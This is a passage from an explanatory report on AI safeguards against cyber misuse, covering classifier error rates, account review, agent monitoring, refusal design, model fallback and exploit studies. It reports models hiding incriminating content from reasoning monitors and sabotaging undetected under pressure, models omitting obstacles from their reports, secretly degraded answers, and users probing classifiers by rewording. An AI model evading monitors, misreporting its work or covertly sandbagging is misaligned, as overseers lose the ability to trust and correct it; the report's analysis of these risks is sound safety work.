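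A second stage increases the share of blocks that are correct. Suppose the slower model reviews those 50,940 requests and confirms 95% of the harmful ones, but also wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones. The system then blocks about 940 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so nearly half its blocks are correct. The slower model processes only about 5% of the traffic. However, the system now misses about 60 harmful requests instead of ten, because either stage can let one through.

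Wrongful blocks also affect some users more than others. If security work made up a tenth of all requests and accounted for all 49,950 wrongful blocks in the first column, security staff would lose about half of their legitimate requests and other users would lose none. The overall rate of 5% would then greatly understate the hospital tester's chance of being wrongly blocked.

Published test results don't fill this gap, because developers choose the examples to be difficult. OpenAI tests its misuse monitor on synthetic examples, borderline cases from real traffic, and conversations that its investigators want the monitor to catch. Developers can use such a set to compare monitors, but its mix of harmful and harmless requests doesn't match everyday use.

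### Projects split into harmless-looking parts

An attacker can divide a project into requests that each look ordinary. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools, so OpenAI assesses the risk of a whole operation as well as of each answer. The thief could ask about the portal's notice in one conversation and for unremarkable pieces of code in others, so no single conversation would give a detector reason to stop him.

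The countermeasure is to review more of the user's activity together. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI gives its monitors more context and switches Astra to a stricter setting, in which the model refuses most dual-use requests it would normally allow. Wider review takes more computing and means the developer examines more of what its customers do. OpenAI limits it to the higher-risk accounts, but first has to identify them.

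When an account passes certain thresholds, OpenAI's systems examine it more closely, and staff sometimes do too. Repeated attempts to chain exploits or to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale can count against it. OpenAI doesn't state the thresholds, and says that they differ between products and will change. Depending on the result, it may:

- monitor the account more closely or block more of its requests;
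- invite the user to apply for trusted access;
- remove the user's access to its most advanced security capabilities;
- suspend or ban the account.

Combining evidence in this way can identify attackers even when they are rare, but only if the evidence is independent. Suppose that one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker whose requests are all harmful, and that the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests. After one flag, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is about 17%. After two, it would be over 97% if the classifier's mistakes were unrelated. For a penetration tester, they are closely related. Whatever made her first request look harmful is probably present in the next one, so she could collect flags as quickly as an attacker.

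More flags therefore can't distinguish the tester from an attacker, but information from outside the conversation might. An invitation to apply for trusted access suits the tester much better than a ban. OpenAI acknowledges that enforcement against accounts is imprecise in dual-use work and will affect some valuable defensive activity.

One account can also carry requests from thousands of people. If a software company builds a help service on OpenAI's model, all its customers' requests go through the company's account. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each end user, so it can restrict one person without cutting off the rest. The company has to add these identifiers, and OpenAI has to trust it to assign them honestly. An attacker can avoid much of this review by spreading the work across several accounts or competing services, unless an identity check or some other signal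 connects them.

Developers can also use detectors to monitor activity without blocking it. *Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic used probes to monitor misuse of that model and relied on restricted access as the other main protection. Monitoring without blocking avoids wrongly stopping vetted defenders, but it may reveal an attack only after the model has helped with it.

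### Long agent sessions

An agent testing the hospital's staging server may take hundreds of steps overnight. The tester states the scope at the start, but a command that depends on that scope may come hours later. A monitor that reads only recent steps can miss a command that exceeds the scope or block one that the tester permitted.

Rereading the whole session at each step takes a lot of computation. If a session has 200 steps of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text), checking each step once means reading 200,000 tokens, while rereading the whole session after every step means reading about 20 million. A developer can reduce this work by saving earlier computation or having the monitor read a summary, but a summary may omit the detail that reveals the attack.

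Small error rates also add up over long sessions. If each of 200 steps has a 0.5% chance of being wrongly flagged, and the errors are independent, about 63% of harmless sessions would be flagged at least once. Real errors cluster, so the true share would be lower, but an error rate that seems negligible in a chat can still ruin an overnight test.

Anthropic gave extra weight to long agent tasks when it trained Opus 5's classifiers, because such tasks can enable widespread abuse. Besides its misuse monitor, which checks for users who want something harmful, OpenAI added a monitor for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the user intended, such as an agent exceeding its instructions. The misalignment monitor checks Astra's written reasoning, its actions and the rest of the conversation, and can pause or end the session if it finds a severe problem.

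This monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step, so the agent doesn't have to wait. OpenAI accepts that harmful actions can therefore happen before the monitor intervenes, and that it may miss some. OpenAI also says the monitoring uses significant computing power. Before the launch, OpenAI said its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. After an interruption, the user may be able to review the action and resume in ChatGPT and Codex, but a task run through OpenAI's programming interface stops.

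Written reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and less often includes anything incriminating. Under artificial conditions in which OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, Astra sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol overall, but a developer would still be unwise to depend on a monitor that works only when the model writes down what it is doing. Actions are harder to disguise, although the monitor needs enough context to interpret them.

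How a customer connects also determines what can be monitored. Some requests through OpenAI's Responses interface arrive without a lasting identifier that links them to earlier ones. OpenAI still checks each request and can send the customer an alert, but it can't assemble the whole session or pause it automatically. A customer can get fuller protection by giving up this kind of connection, but it must then change its software and let OpenAI link its requests.

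### Customers whose data is not retained

Account review depends on records, which the developer doesn't have for customers with zero data retention agreements. Hospitals, for example, have good reasons to want one. Detectors can still check each request while the model handles it, but the developer can't search past requests for a pattern that became suspicious a week later.

OpenAI runs its misalignment monitor for these customers too. Because it keeps no content, it can't always explain in detail why it paused or ended a session. The tester might learn that the system stopped her agent but not which command caused it. Business customers can arrange to receive alerts in their own security systems, so the hospital could investigate using its own logs.

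Another option is to require data retention for the most capable models. A commenter in alvis's forum thread *Claude Opus 5* says that Anthropic keeps data from Fable for 30 days but has no such requirement for general users of Opus 5. He thinks this difference matters more to organisations than the models' relative performance. He also says the retention rule is why Fable has no score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark.

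A developer with a retention rule may lose customers who can't let it hold their sensitive records. If the customer stores the records instead, as Anthropic plans for some organisations, the customer has to keep them safe and available, and a dishonest customer has a reason to tamper with them.

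## Refusing a request and offering a safe alternative

When the system classifies the tester's request as too risky, a flat refusal is only one possible response. The choice of response affects whether she can finish her work another way.

### Six possible responses

| Response | What the tester would receive | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | A short statement that the model won't help | The sender has declared a wish to do harm, or no version of the task is acceptable |
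| Partial answer | An explanation of the flaw, without working code | Only the detail is dangerous |
| Clarifying question | "Do you need to know whether the server is vulnerable, or proof that someone can break in?" | The reply would change the task, and a lie would unlock nothing dangerous |
| Safer alternative | A way to check the server's version and settings | The legitimate aim doesn't depend on the risky part |
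| Transfer to a less capable model | An answer from an older model | The danger comes from the newer model's greater skill |
| Referral to verification | A link to the right access programme | The task is legitimate for some people, and evidence could show who they are |

A good reply often combines several of these. Asking what the tester needs to find out is more useful than asking "Are you authorized?", since she may not need an exploit at all. The authorization question would add little and would show the thief which claim to make.

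A referral helps only if it names an access level that covers both the task and the model. Daybreak Blue is usually enough for writing a proof-of-concept exploit with GPT-5.6 Sol, but according to OpenAI, it relaxes no safeguards on GPT-6 Astra unless the organisation also has Red approval. If the tester were using Astra and the refusal sent her to Blue, she could complete the application and still get the same refusal.

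### Training a model to answer within limits

Developers used to train models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows that a request's wording can easily mislead such a model. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded request for technical details about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same details. The paper proposes training based on whether the answer is safe instead of what the user intends, and OpenAI used this approach for GPT-5. Given the neutral request, GPT-5 withheld the figures but pointed to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers.

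The training has two stages. In the first, the team gives a reasoning model a request and the written safety policy for its topic. The model reasons about the policy and answers, and a second model removes unsafe answers. The team then trains the new model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, but not the policy text, so that it learns to apply the policy without being given the text. The examples teach it to choose among a full answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal with a reason and constructive alternatives.

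In the second stage, the model practises by writing answers, and two other models score each one between 0 and 1. One score, *s*, measures how well the answer keeps to the policy, and the other, *h*, measures how helpful it is. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

In an example with invented scores, suppose the model writes a working exploit for the hospital's tester. The answer is very helpful (*h* = 1) but seriously breaks the policy (*s* = 0), so its reward is 0. A bare refusal is safe (*s* = 1) but nearly useless (*h* = 0.1), so its reward is 0.1. A refusal that includes a good way to check the server might get 0.7, because *h* also counts indirect help towards the user's goal. The reward therefore favours offering a useful alternative when a full answer would break the policy.

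Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores can favor an answer that slightly violates the policy over a safe redirect. An answer with slightly too much detail might score 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, giving a product of 0.76, which is higher than the redirect's. How much this matters depends on how sharply the safety score falls for small violations.

OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy on illicit behaviour. Requests are now judged by whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than by whether the user is seeking instructions for wrongdoing. Stated intent still counts, so if someone says he wants to steal from a hospital's database, the model should politely refuse to give him even general information that it would give to others.

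### What the experiments found

Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers per prompt. In the controlled comparison, two models differed only in their safety training. The model with the new training gave safer answers to dual-use prompts and about equally safe answers to harmless and malicious ones. Its safe answers were also slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts, they scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, but part of that gain comes from the scoring rules, under which a hard refusal always gets the lowest mark.

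GPT-5 also gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the method's effect.

The team then showed answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour to human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy. In the controlled comparison, the reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, and called the rest ties. The share of answers they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the new model.

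On malicious requests about illicit behaviour, the category that includes hacking, however, the new model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. The team argues that these extra failures were probably less severe, since the new model's unsafe answers generally contained less dangerous detail. That is plausible, but one would still expect a model that tries to say something useful to everyone to fail more often on such requests.

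The evidence for security work is indirect because the study's results combine cybersecurity with other illicit behaviour. OpenAI also ran the study itself. A general answer may be less useful in security than in other fields. A student can learn a lot about a virus from an overview, but an overview of the flaw would mostly repeat the published notice that the hospital's tester already has.

### What later models use

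OpenAI still assesses its models this way. Two of its documents from October, the update *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* for GPT-6.1 Terra, have sections on safe completions, and the addendum has another one for agents. OpenAI may have changed the training since 2025.

A new model can also stop refusing requests that earlier models refused. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with the classifiers off, rarely refused to help evade the screening of dangerous biological material, as earlier models had. After the outside testers reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers had been compensating for the model's own failure to refuse.

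OpenAI made GPT-6.2 more likely to refuse security requests. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after the models became easier to jailbreak. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges this restricts some legitimate vulnerability research and makes the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even on permitted security tasks. Safe-completion training has therefore not removed the trade-off between refusing legitimate requests and helping with harmful ones.

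Researchers are also trying to improve refusals without changing which requests a model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's decision to refuse and steers the rest of the reply towards an explanation and constructive alternatives. This would suit requests that a developer never wants the model to answer, even in part.

### Handing the request to a weaker model

A developer can also offer an alternative outside the model. When Anthropic's classifiers block a request to Claude Fable 5, a less capable model can answer it. At launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 handled all such requests. By mid-October, it handled only the security requests, and Opus 5 handled those about biology and chemistry, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Anthropic applied the same arrangement to Fable 5.1.

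When a request is blocked, Anthropic's own apps switch to the older model automatically unless the user has turned this off. The app reruns the request on the older model, shows a notice, and labels the answer with the model that produced it. The conversation stays on the older model until the user switches back, which may trigger another block if the flagged request is still in the conversation. If automatic switching is off, the conversation pauses so that the user can edit the message or choose another model.

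The fallback model has to be weak in the skill that makes the request dangerous. Anthropic explains that it sends biology requests to Opus 5 because that model is less able than Fable to help a malicious user. Opus 5 would be a poor choice for security requests because it writes exploits far better than Opus 4.8 does. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 pass requests for exploits, penetration testing and vulnerability searches in compiled software to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

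A transfer works best for harmless requests that the classifier has blocked by mistake. If a colleague of the tester asks how to install the patch and the classifier blocks the question, Opus 4.8 can probably answer it just as well. The tester's own request would probably be blocked again, because Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards against exploit development. In that case, Anthropic suggests editing the message or applying for verification.

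OpenAI transferred requests automatically with GPT-5.3-Codex, but has since moved towards letting users choose. In June, when its systems ran an additional safety check on a GPT-5.6 request, the user could wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI promised that this control would not switch models without telling the user.

### Three replies to the hospital's tester

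Suppose the tester sends her exploit request without elevated access. In these invented replies, the model withholds the exploit each time.

The first is a bare refusal:

> I'm sorry, but I can't help with that.

The tester doesn't know whether the problem is the exploit, the wording or her account. She may try a model with fewer safeguards, or rephrase the request several times, which could make her account look more suspicious. The thief gets no help either, but he learns that this request fails.

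The second offers vague help:

> Flaws of this kind can be serious. Keep your systems up to date, follow security best practice, and consider consulting a professional.

This reply sounds more helpful, but the tester is the professional, and she still can't tell the head of IT whether the portal is at risk. The reply also doesn't state that the model is refusing, so a less experienced user might think the model had answered as well as it could. The thief gains nothing from the reply. On Yuan and colleagues' scale, such general safety advice would score 2 out of 4 and the bare refusal 1, but the advice would be little more useful to the tester.

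The third gives a specific redirect:

> I can't write code that triggers this flaw, because I can't confirm that the server's owner has approved a test. You may be able to answer the question without it. The vendor's advisory lists the affected versions and the setting that has to be on. If you paste in the staging server's version, that setting and the relevant firewall rules, with passwords removed, I can check whether they meet the conditions for the attack. I can also help you plan the patch and the outage. If your head of IT needs a demonstration, the hospital can apply for verified access that covers exploit validation.

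The tester can act on this the same afternoon. If the setting is off, she has good evidence that the published attack won't work. If the version and setting match and the firewall leaves the route open, the head of IT has a strong reason to patch without waiting for a demonstration. The check could still be wrong, for example if another part of the hospital's set-up blocks the attack, and the model should say so if she asks for certainty.

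The thief gains little, because he can already read the notice and doesn't have the server's configuration. He would gain more if the model had offered a program that checks the version from outside, since he could run it against every hospital he found. A redirect is therefore safer when it requires access that only the owner's staff have.

The alternative also has to be one the tester can use. The model should not offer a check that it will refuse in the next message, or refer the tester to a programme that doesn't cover her task.

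### Blocks that users have documented

Individual accounts show how refusals work in practice but not how often they happen, because people rarely post about requests that succeeded.

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for interesting patterns in new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. The system blocked the request and displayed a message that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. The message included the name of the restriction, a link to the verification form, and a suggestion to start a new session or switch to an older model.

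The referral led Anthropic to approve Helton for dual-use work a few days later. The approval excluded ransomware, which the policy forbids for everyone, but Helton shows Claude Code writing some anyway, even though the safeguards had earlier blocked his question about configuration.

Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, points to at least six bug reports about wrongful blocks in OpenAI's Codex and associates them with ordinary programming terms such as "secrets" and "token". Anthropic's classifiers can also react to text the user never typed, because they check files, search results and anything else the model reads. The tester's pasted security notice could therefore cause a block even if her own question was harmless. Unless the message explained this, she would reword the wrong text.

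The wording also affects how users understand a block. Anthropic's message to Helton suggested that he had broken a rule. OpenAI's help page says a safety notice does not by itself mean the user has violated its policies, which is fairer when many blocks are mistakes. But the notice may say only "This content can't be shown", so users have to find the help page to learn this.

OpenAI and Anthropic both take reports of mistaken blocks. OpenAI asks users whose legitimate requests fail repeatedly to send its support staff the exact message, model, time, request ID and a redacted description of the task. It warns that clicking the thumbs-down button does not immediately lift extra checks on an account. In June, ClaudeDevs directed users to a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button in Anthropic's apps, and an appeal form for API requests (*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards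 visible after backlash*). These reports help the companies tune their classifiers, but a tester whose authorization lasts two weeks needs a way to continue working that doesn't depend on the outcome of an appeal.

### Alternatives that leak or mislead

A redirect fails as a safeguard if it still supplies the harmful information. A model might decline to write an exploit and then "explain the concept" in steps that a competent programmer could turn into code within minutes. A reviewer who checks only whether the reply begins with a refusal would miss this. Harmful information can also get through if a block comes too late. If Anthropic's classifier interrupts Fable 5 in the middle of an answer, the text already sent stays in the response.

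Users may not know when a safeguard has weakened the help they get. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a policy of making its answers less effective, without telling the user, when it detected work on developing the most advanced language models. Two days later, after a public outcry, Anthropic reversed the policy. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology and its promise to announce these fallbacks in the same way as those for security and biology. In February, when OpenAI's safeguards switched users from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, only a test version of its command-line tool told them. OpenAI promised to add the notice to its other products within days.

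Secretly weakening an answer would be especially harmful in security testing. If the model gave the tester deliberately broken exploit code, she might conclude from its failure that the server was safe, and the hospital might postpone the patch. A refusal would leave her without evidence but would not mislead her about the server's safety.

### Agents that stop midway or report success

Refusals are harder to notice when a model runs as an agent, because there may be no one reading the conversation. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that when a request is blocked, the customer's software receives a normal response with a field that marks it as a refusal. Software that checks only for error codes may treat the task as finished. The response can also include a category, such as "cyber", and an explanation, but these are sometimes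 missing.

Developers who want Anthropic's API to switch to a weaker model after Fable refuses a request must ask for this fallback in every call, including calls from a retry button or a secondary agent. If several agents work on one job, only the agent that receives the refusal switches, and the others stay on Fable. Sending the same request to Fable again produces another refusal. A refusal can also cut off a tool command partway, leaving text that the customer's software can't read.

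Suppose the hospital's agent has to check the version, run the approved demonstration and write a report. If a classifier blocks the demonstration, a poorly designed program may skip to the report and list no successful attacks. The head of IT would then mistake an untested server for a safe one. The report needs a separate "not tested" entry that gives the reason, and the software should fill it in from the refusal record, not the agent's account.

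Infobae reports that OpenAI is investigating why GPT-6.2 Astra leaves obstacles out of its accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

### How much to explain

A detailed refusal would let the tester clear up a misunderstanding in one attempt, but it would also show the thief what to reword. Anthropic said it hid the language-model safeguard for this reason. It said visible safeguards "can be probed", so they would have taken longer to make robust, while a hidden one could be narrower and flag fewer harmless requests.

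Secrecy gives less protection than it seems to, though that argument has some force. An attacker can learn a lot from whether each attempt succeeds, even without being given a reason, and he has more time for this than a tester with a server to patch. The companies' own advice also encourages rewording. Anthropic says that editing a message before retrying often helps. OpenAI suggests narrowing the request to a defensive outcome and leaving out unnecessary exploit details, though it adds that new wording doesn't change whether a request is allowed. The tester changes the task if she follows this advice and asks for a configuration check, but the thief may change only the description, so the system has to judge what the new answer would contain.

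Developers can also make probing more expensive. Since June, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charges apply to biology, attempts to copy the model's reasoning, and language-model development, where Anthropic says its false-positive rates are lowest. Security requests blocked at that stage remain free, which implies that the security classifiers have higher false-positive rates. This is fair to defenders, but it also lets attackers keep probing those classifiers cheaply.

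A sensible refusal would include the category of the declined work, whether the user's text or an attached file caused the block, and what evidence or change of task would allow the model to help. It would leave out scores, thresholds and the exact words that triggered the classifier. A security tester needs to know that exploit code requires proof of authorization and that a configuration check doesn't. This information gives an attacker little help, because the authorization requirement is already in the developer's published policy and a configuration check is of little use without the server's configuration.

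## Pairing attack information with defences and limiting it to test systems

When a model gives information about an attack, its developer can still influence who benefits most. One way is defensive pairing, which adds the means to defend against the attack. Another is lab-safe output, which keeps any demonstration isolated and harmless. Neither is a settled standard, so two developers could claim to follow the same one and still train their models to give very different answers.

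### What a paired answer contains

A full paired answer explains how a weakness arises, how to tell whether a system is exposed, how to recognise an attack that uses the weakness, how to fix the weakness, and how to check the fix. The table applies this to the hospital's portal. The middle column shows what the tester should get from a general model with its usual safeguards. The right column shows what the model could add once the hospital has verified access and the head of IT has given written permission for the test.

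| Part | Default access | Added after authorization |
|---|---|---|
| How the weakness arises | The general type of mistake, the affected versions and the setting that exposes it | Enough detail to judge whether a temporary workaround closes every route to the flaw |
| How to confirm exposure | A comparison of the server's version, setting and firewall rules with the published notice | One demonstration that makes the staging server print a fixed phrase |
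| How to detect its use | Which logs to search, and a monitoring rule for programs that the portal has no reason to start | A test of that rule against the traces the demonstration left |
| How to repair it | Steps for installing the patch, and a setting or firewall rule to use until then | Nothing further |
| How to check the repair | Confirmation of the new version, and a test that patients can still book appointments | A repeat of the demonstration, which should now fail |

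Default access provides most of the defensive value because it already covers patching and reading logs. The demonstration mainly adds evidence about whether something in the hospital's set-up already blocks the attack and, later, whether the patch has installed and works.

The access level matters far more for the demonstration. According to Help Net Security, the safeguards in Anthropic's benchmark of multistage operations stopped all 50 trials at the first prompt when the user had no verified access. With Red Team settings, the model completed 34 of the 50. The hospital's single check is much simpler than those operations, so the results are only a rough guide to what the tester would see.

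### Limiting a demonstration

Testers can limit a demonstration by target, effect and environment. The hospital's target is a single address listed in its scope record. The effect is a printed phrase, and the environment is a staging copy with made-up patients and no route to the live systems.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic that used similar limits. For Firefox, the model worked without internet access, and the program it wrote had to read a random secret from a file that should have been out of reach. The program couldn't guess the secret, so reading it proved that the attack worked, and exposing it did no harm because it had no other use. For Windows, the program had to raise its rights from an ordinary user's to the highest on the system. The graders rebuilt each program and ran it on a fresh virtual machine,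 a simulated computer that the model had never touched.

The Firefox graders also ran every program on a patched copy and counted it only if it failed there. Without this comparison, they could have mistaken an unrelated fault for the flaw they were testing.

These limits make an exploit safe only while someone trustworthy controls where it runs, and the code can still exist after the test ends. A line that checks the server's address keeps an honest tester from hitting the live portal by accident, but someone who steals the code can delete that line. The thief can also replace the harmless effect with a damaging one, because the difficult part of most exploits is gaining control, which the code already does.

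A service could run the test itself and return only the result, without releasing the code. But it would need an accurate copy of the system, including the settings and firewall rules that the hospital's result depends on.

### Products that find, validate and patch

Some security products take over much of this work. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security* documentation, the tool of that name connects to a customer's code and then works in three steps:

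1. It builds a threat model, a description of what the software must protect and whom it trusts, and uses it to look for likely flaws in each change to the code.
2. It validates the strongest findings in an isolated environment. Where a finding comes with commands or tests to verify it, the tool runs them there and attaches the output as evidence.
3. It suggests a patch for the customer's programmers to review.

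The threat model prevents some false alarms. *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source projects, gives the example of software that only an administrator can run. A report that such software allows privileged actions does not describe a vulnerability, because the administrator already has those privileges. Maintainers may still spend hours or days on each report before they can dismiss it.

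Codex Security can produce attack code as well as patches. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* says that the tool can create working proofs of concept if the customer sets up an environment that matches the project. A software team can use these to confirm a flaw in its own product. But anyone can copy an open-source project into their own account, so a connection to the code is weak evidence that the customer is responsible for it.

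Anthropic gives Claude Security customers more limited access to Mythos 5. They can't prompt it directly, but they receive findings, each with a category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix. Customers implement the fix with whichever models they already have in Claude Code, and a person must approve every patch. They can still learn where a flaw is from a detailed finding.

Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) warns that human checks of AI-written patches may become a bottleneck, especially for smaller organisations. But skipping the check is also risky, because an automatic update can break a working system. For example, a patch might close a flaw in a hospital's system but lose its appointments.

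The tester can't use either product to answer the original question, because the hospital doesn't have the portal's source code. The hospital could scan the appointment software it wrote itself, and the portal's maker could scan the portal before the next release.

### Confirmed flaws and repaired flaws

Finding a flaw makes people safer only after a maintainer has confirmed and fixed it and users have installed the fix. Developers still tend to report first how many flaws their models found.

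OpenAI reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for EU institutions, reviewed 27 software projects using models from OpenAI, among others. Software maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them. This is good evidence that the models' findings can be accurate, because the people judging them knew the code. But OpenAI's summary doesn't include how many issues the models raised in total or how many the maintainers fixed. If the maintainers started with the most convincing reports, the confirmation rate across all reports would be lower.

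OpenAI also describes two smaller projects that led to repairs. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have published fixes. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* reports that the most serious flaw could have let an attacker take over user accounts. CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, used the models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik routers. Its researchers tested the findings on real systems and, after MikroTik released fixes, confirmed that these prevented the attacks they had observed. Ten flaws are too few to establish a success rate, but the Polish team completed every step from finding the flaws to checking the repairs.

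Anthropic's Project Glasswing has produced far larger numbers, but the 129,000 vulnerabilities that the surveyed partners verified in their own systems are difficult for outsiders to check. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic originally required partners to keep findings inside the programme. Since May, partners have been able to share them at their own discretion.

Anthropic's own scans of open-source software are easier to follow because it publishes running totals. The May figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026), except those for candidates, which come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck.

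| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported findings | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it, so the top row is not a count of known flaws. The figures for the two dates aren't strictly comparable either, because Anthropic had removed many duplicates from its reported total by November.

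Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's analysis, counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. The ledger's reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, close to the dashboard's 5,087, so the two sources probably cover the same findings but differ in when a finding counts as fixed. Even using the higher count of fixes, about seven in eight reported flaws had no known patch.

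The accuracy figures also need careful reading. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings the model had rated high or critical in severity. They judged 90.6% to be real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, so the model had overstated more than a third. By November, Anthropic put the share of real findings at 94.2%. Garrity questions how that rate could rise while duplicates accumulated. At least part of the answer is that Anthropic counts duplicates, and flaws that maintainers decline to fix, as true positives. The rate also covers only findings that an outside security firm has reviewed.

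Maintainers can get worse results from reports that have had less review. curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, its maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. One project can't establish a general rate, but curl's maintainers had to deal with about three false reports for every one they confirmed.

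Review is slow. In October, Anthropic said it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. In the spring, other maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down so they had time to design patches.

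In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier finds it suspicious that so few flaws have patches, and he objects that Anthropic won't release the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since describing an unpatched flaw publicly would help attackers. As a partial remedy, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding and releases the details once the disclosure period ends. After the release, outsiders can confirm that Anthropic hasn't altered the record, but until then they can't tell whether the flaw is real.

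### What an attacker can learn from a patch

Adding a defence to an answer leaves the attack information intact. An attacker who receives an exploit and a detection rule can still use the exploit, and the rule may even help him by showing which traces defenders will look for.

A patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes. Anyone can compare the software before and after the patch and work out the original mistake from what changed. Attackers have long done this to reach systems whose owners have not yet installed the patch. Security researchers call flaws with a published fix N-days. This work often used to take experts weeks.

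Xiao and colleagues measured how much models could speed up turning security patches into exploits. They gave six Claude models 18 recent security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs programs embedded in web pages. The models received the code changes and both versions of the engine, but not the advisory or the original bug report. Each had three attempts per patch, first to trigger the flaw and then to turn the resulting crash into an exploit. The Windows test used 21 patches for the core of the operating system, and the models had Microsoft's short public notices but no source code. Anthropic had turned off the safeguards it applies to its public models for these tests.

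| Model | Firefox flaws triggered, of 18 | Firefox exploits, of 18 | Windows flaws triggered, of 21 | Windows exploits, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The patches had been public for a median of 19 days before Mozilla released a version of Firefox that included them. An attacker with the same model could therefore have had exploits ready well before most users could install the fix.

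The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in computing charges, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated exploitation as less likely or unlikely for 14 of the 21 flaws, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one. A hospital that uses such ratings to decide which patches can wait may need to rely on them less.

The study doesn't measure complete attacks. The Firefox exploits worked against the browser's engine running alone, and the Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. An attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Anthropic also tested its own models, and the results for a web portal could be quite different. Still, writing the exploit was the part that most depended on scarce expertise, and the model did it within hours.

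The patch for the hospital's portal is already public, so every day spent proving that the flaw is exploitable gives attackers another day to build an exploit. A good paired answer would tell the tester to apply the temporary setting or firewall rule immediately and schedule the patch, even if the head of IT still wants proof. Patching delays are common. In an ENISA survey, 45% of companies that manage IT services for others took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems, according to Help Net Security.

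The model should also distinguish between helping someone install a patch and explaining what the patch changed. The tester needs only the installation steps. An analysis of the changed code would save the thief part of the work that Xiao and colleagues assigned to their models.

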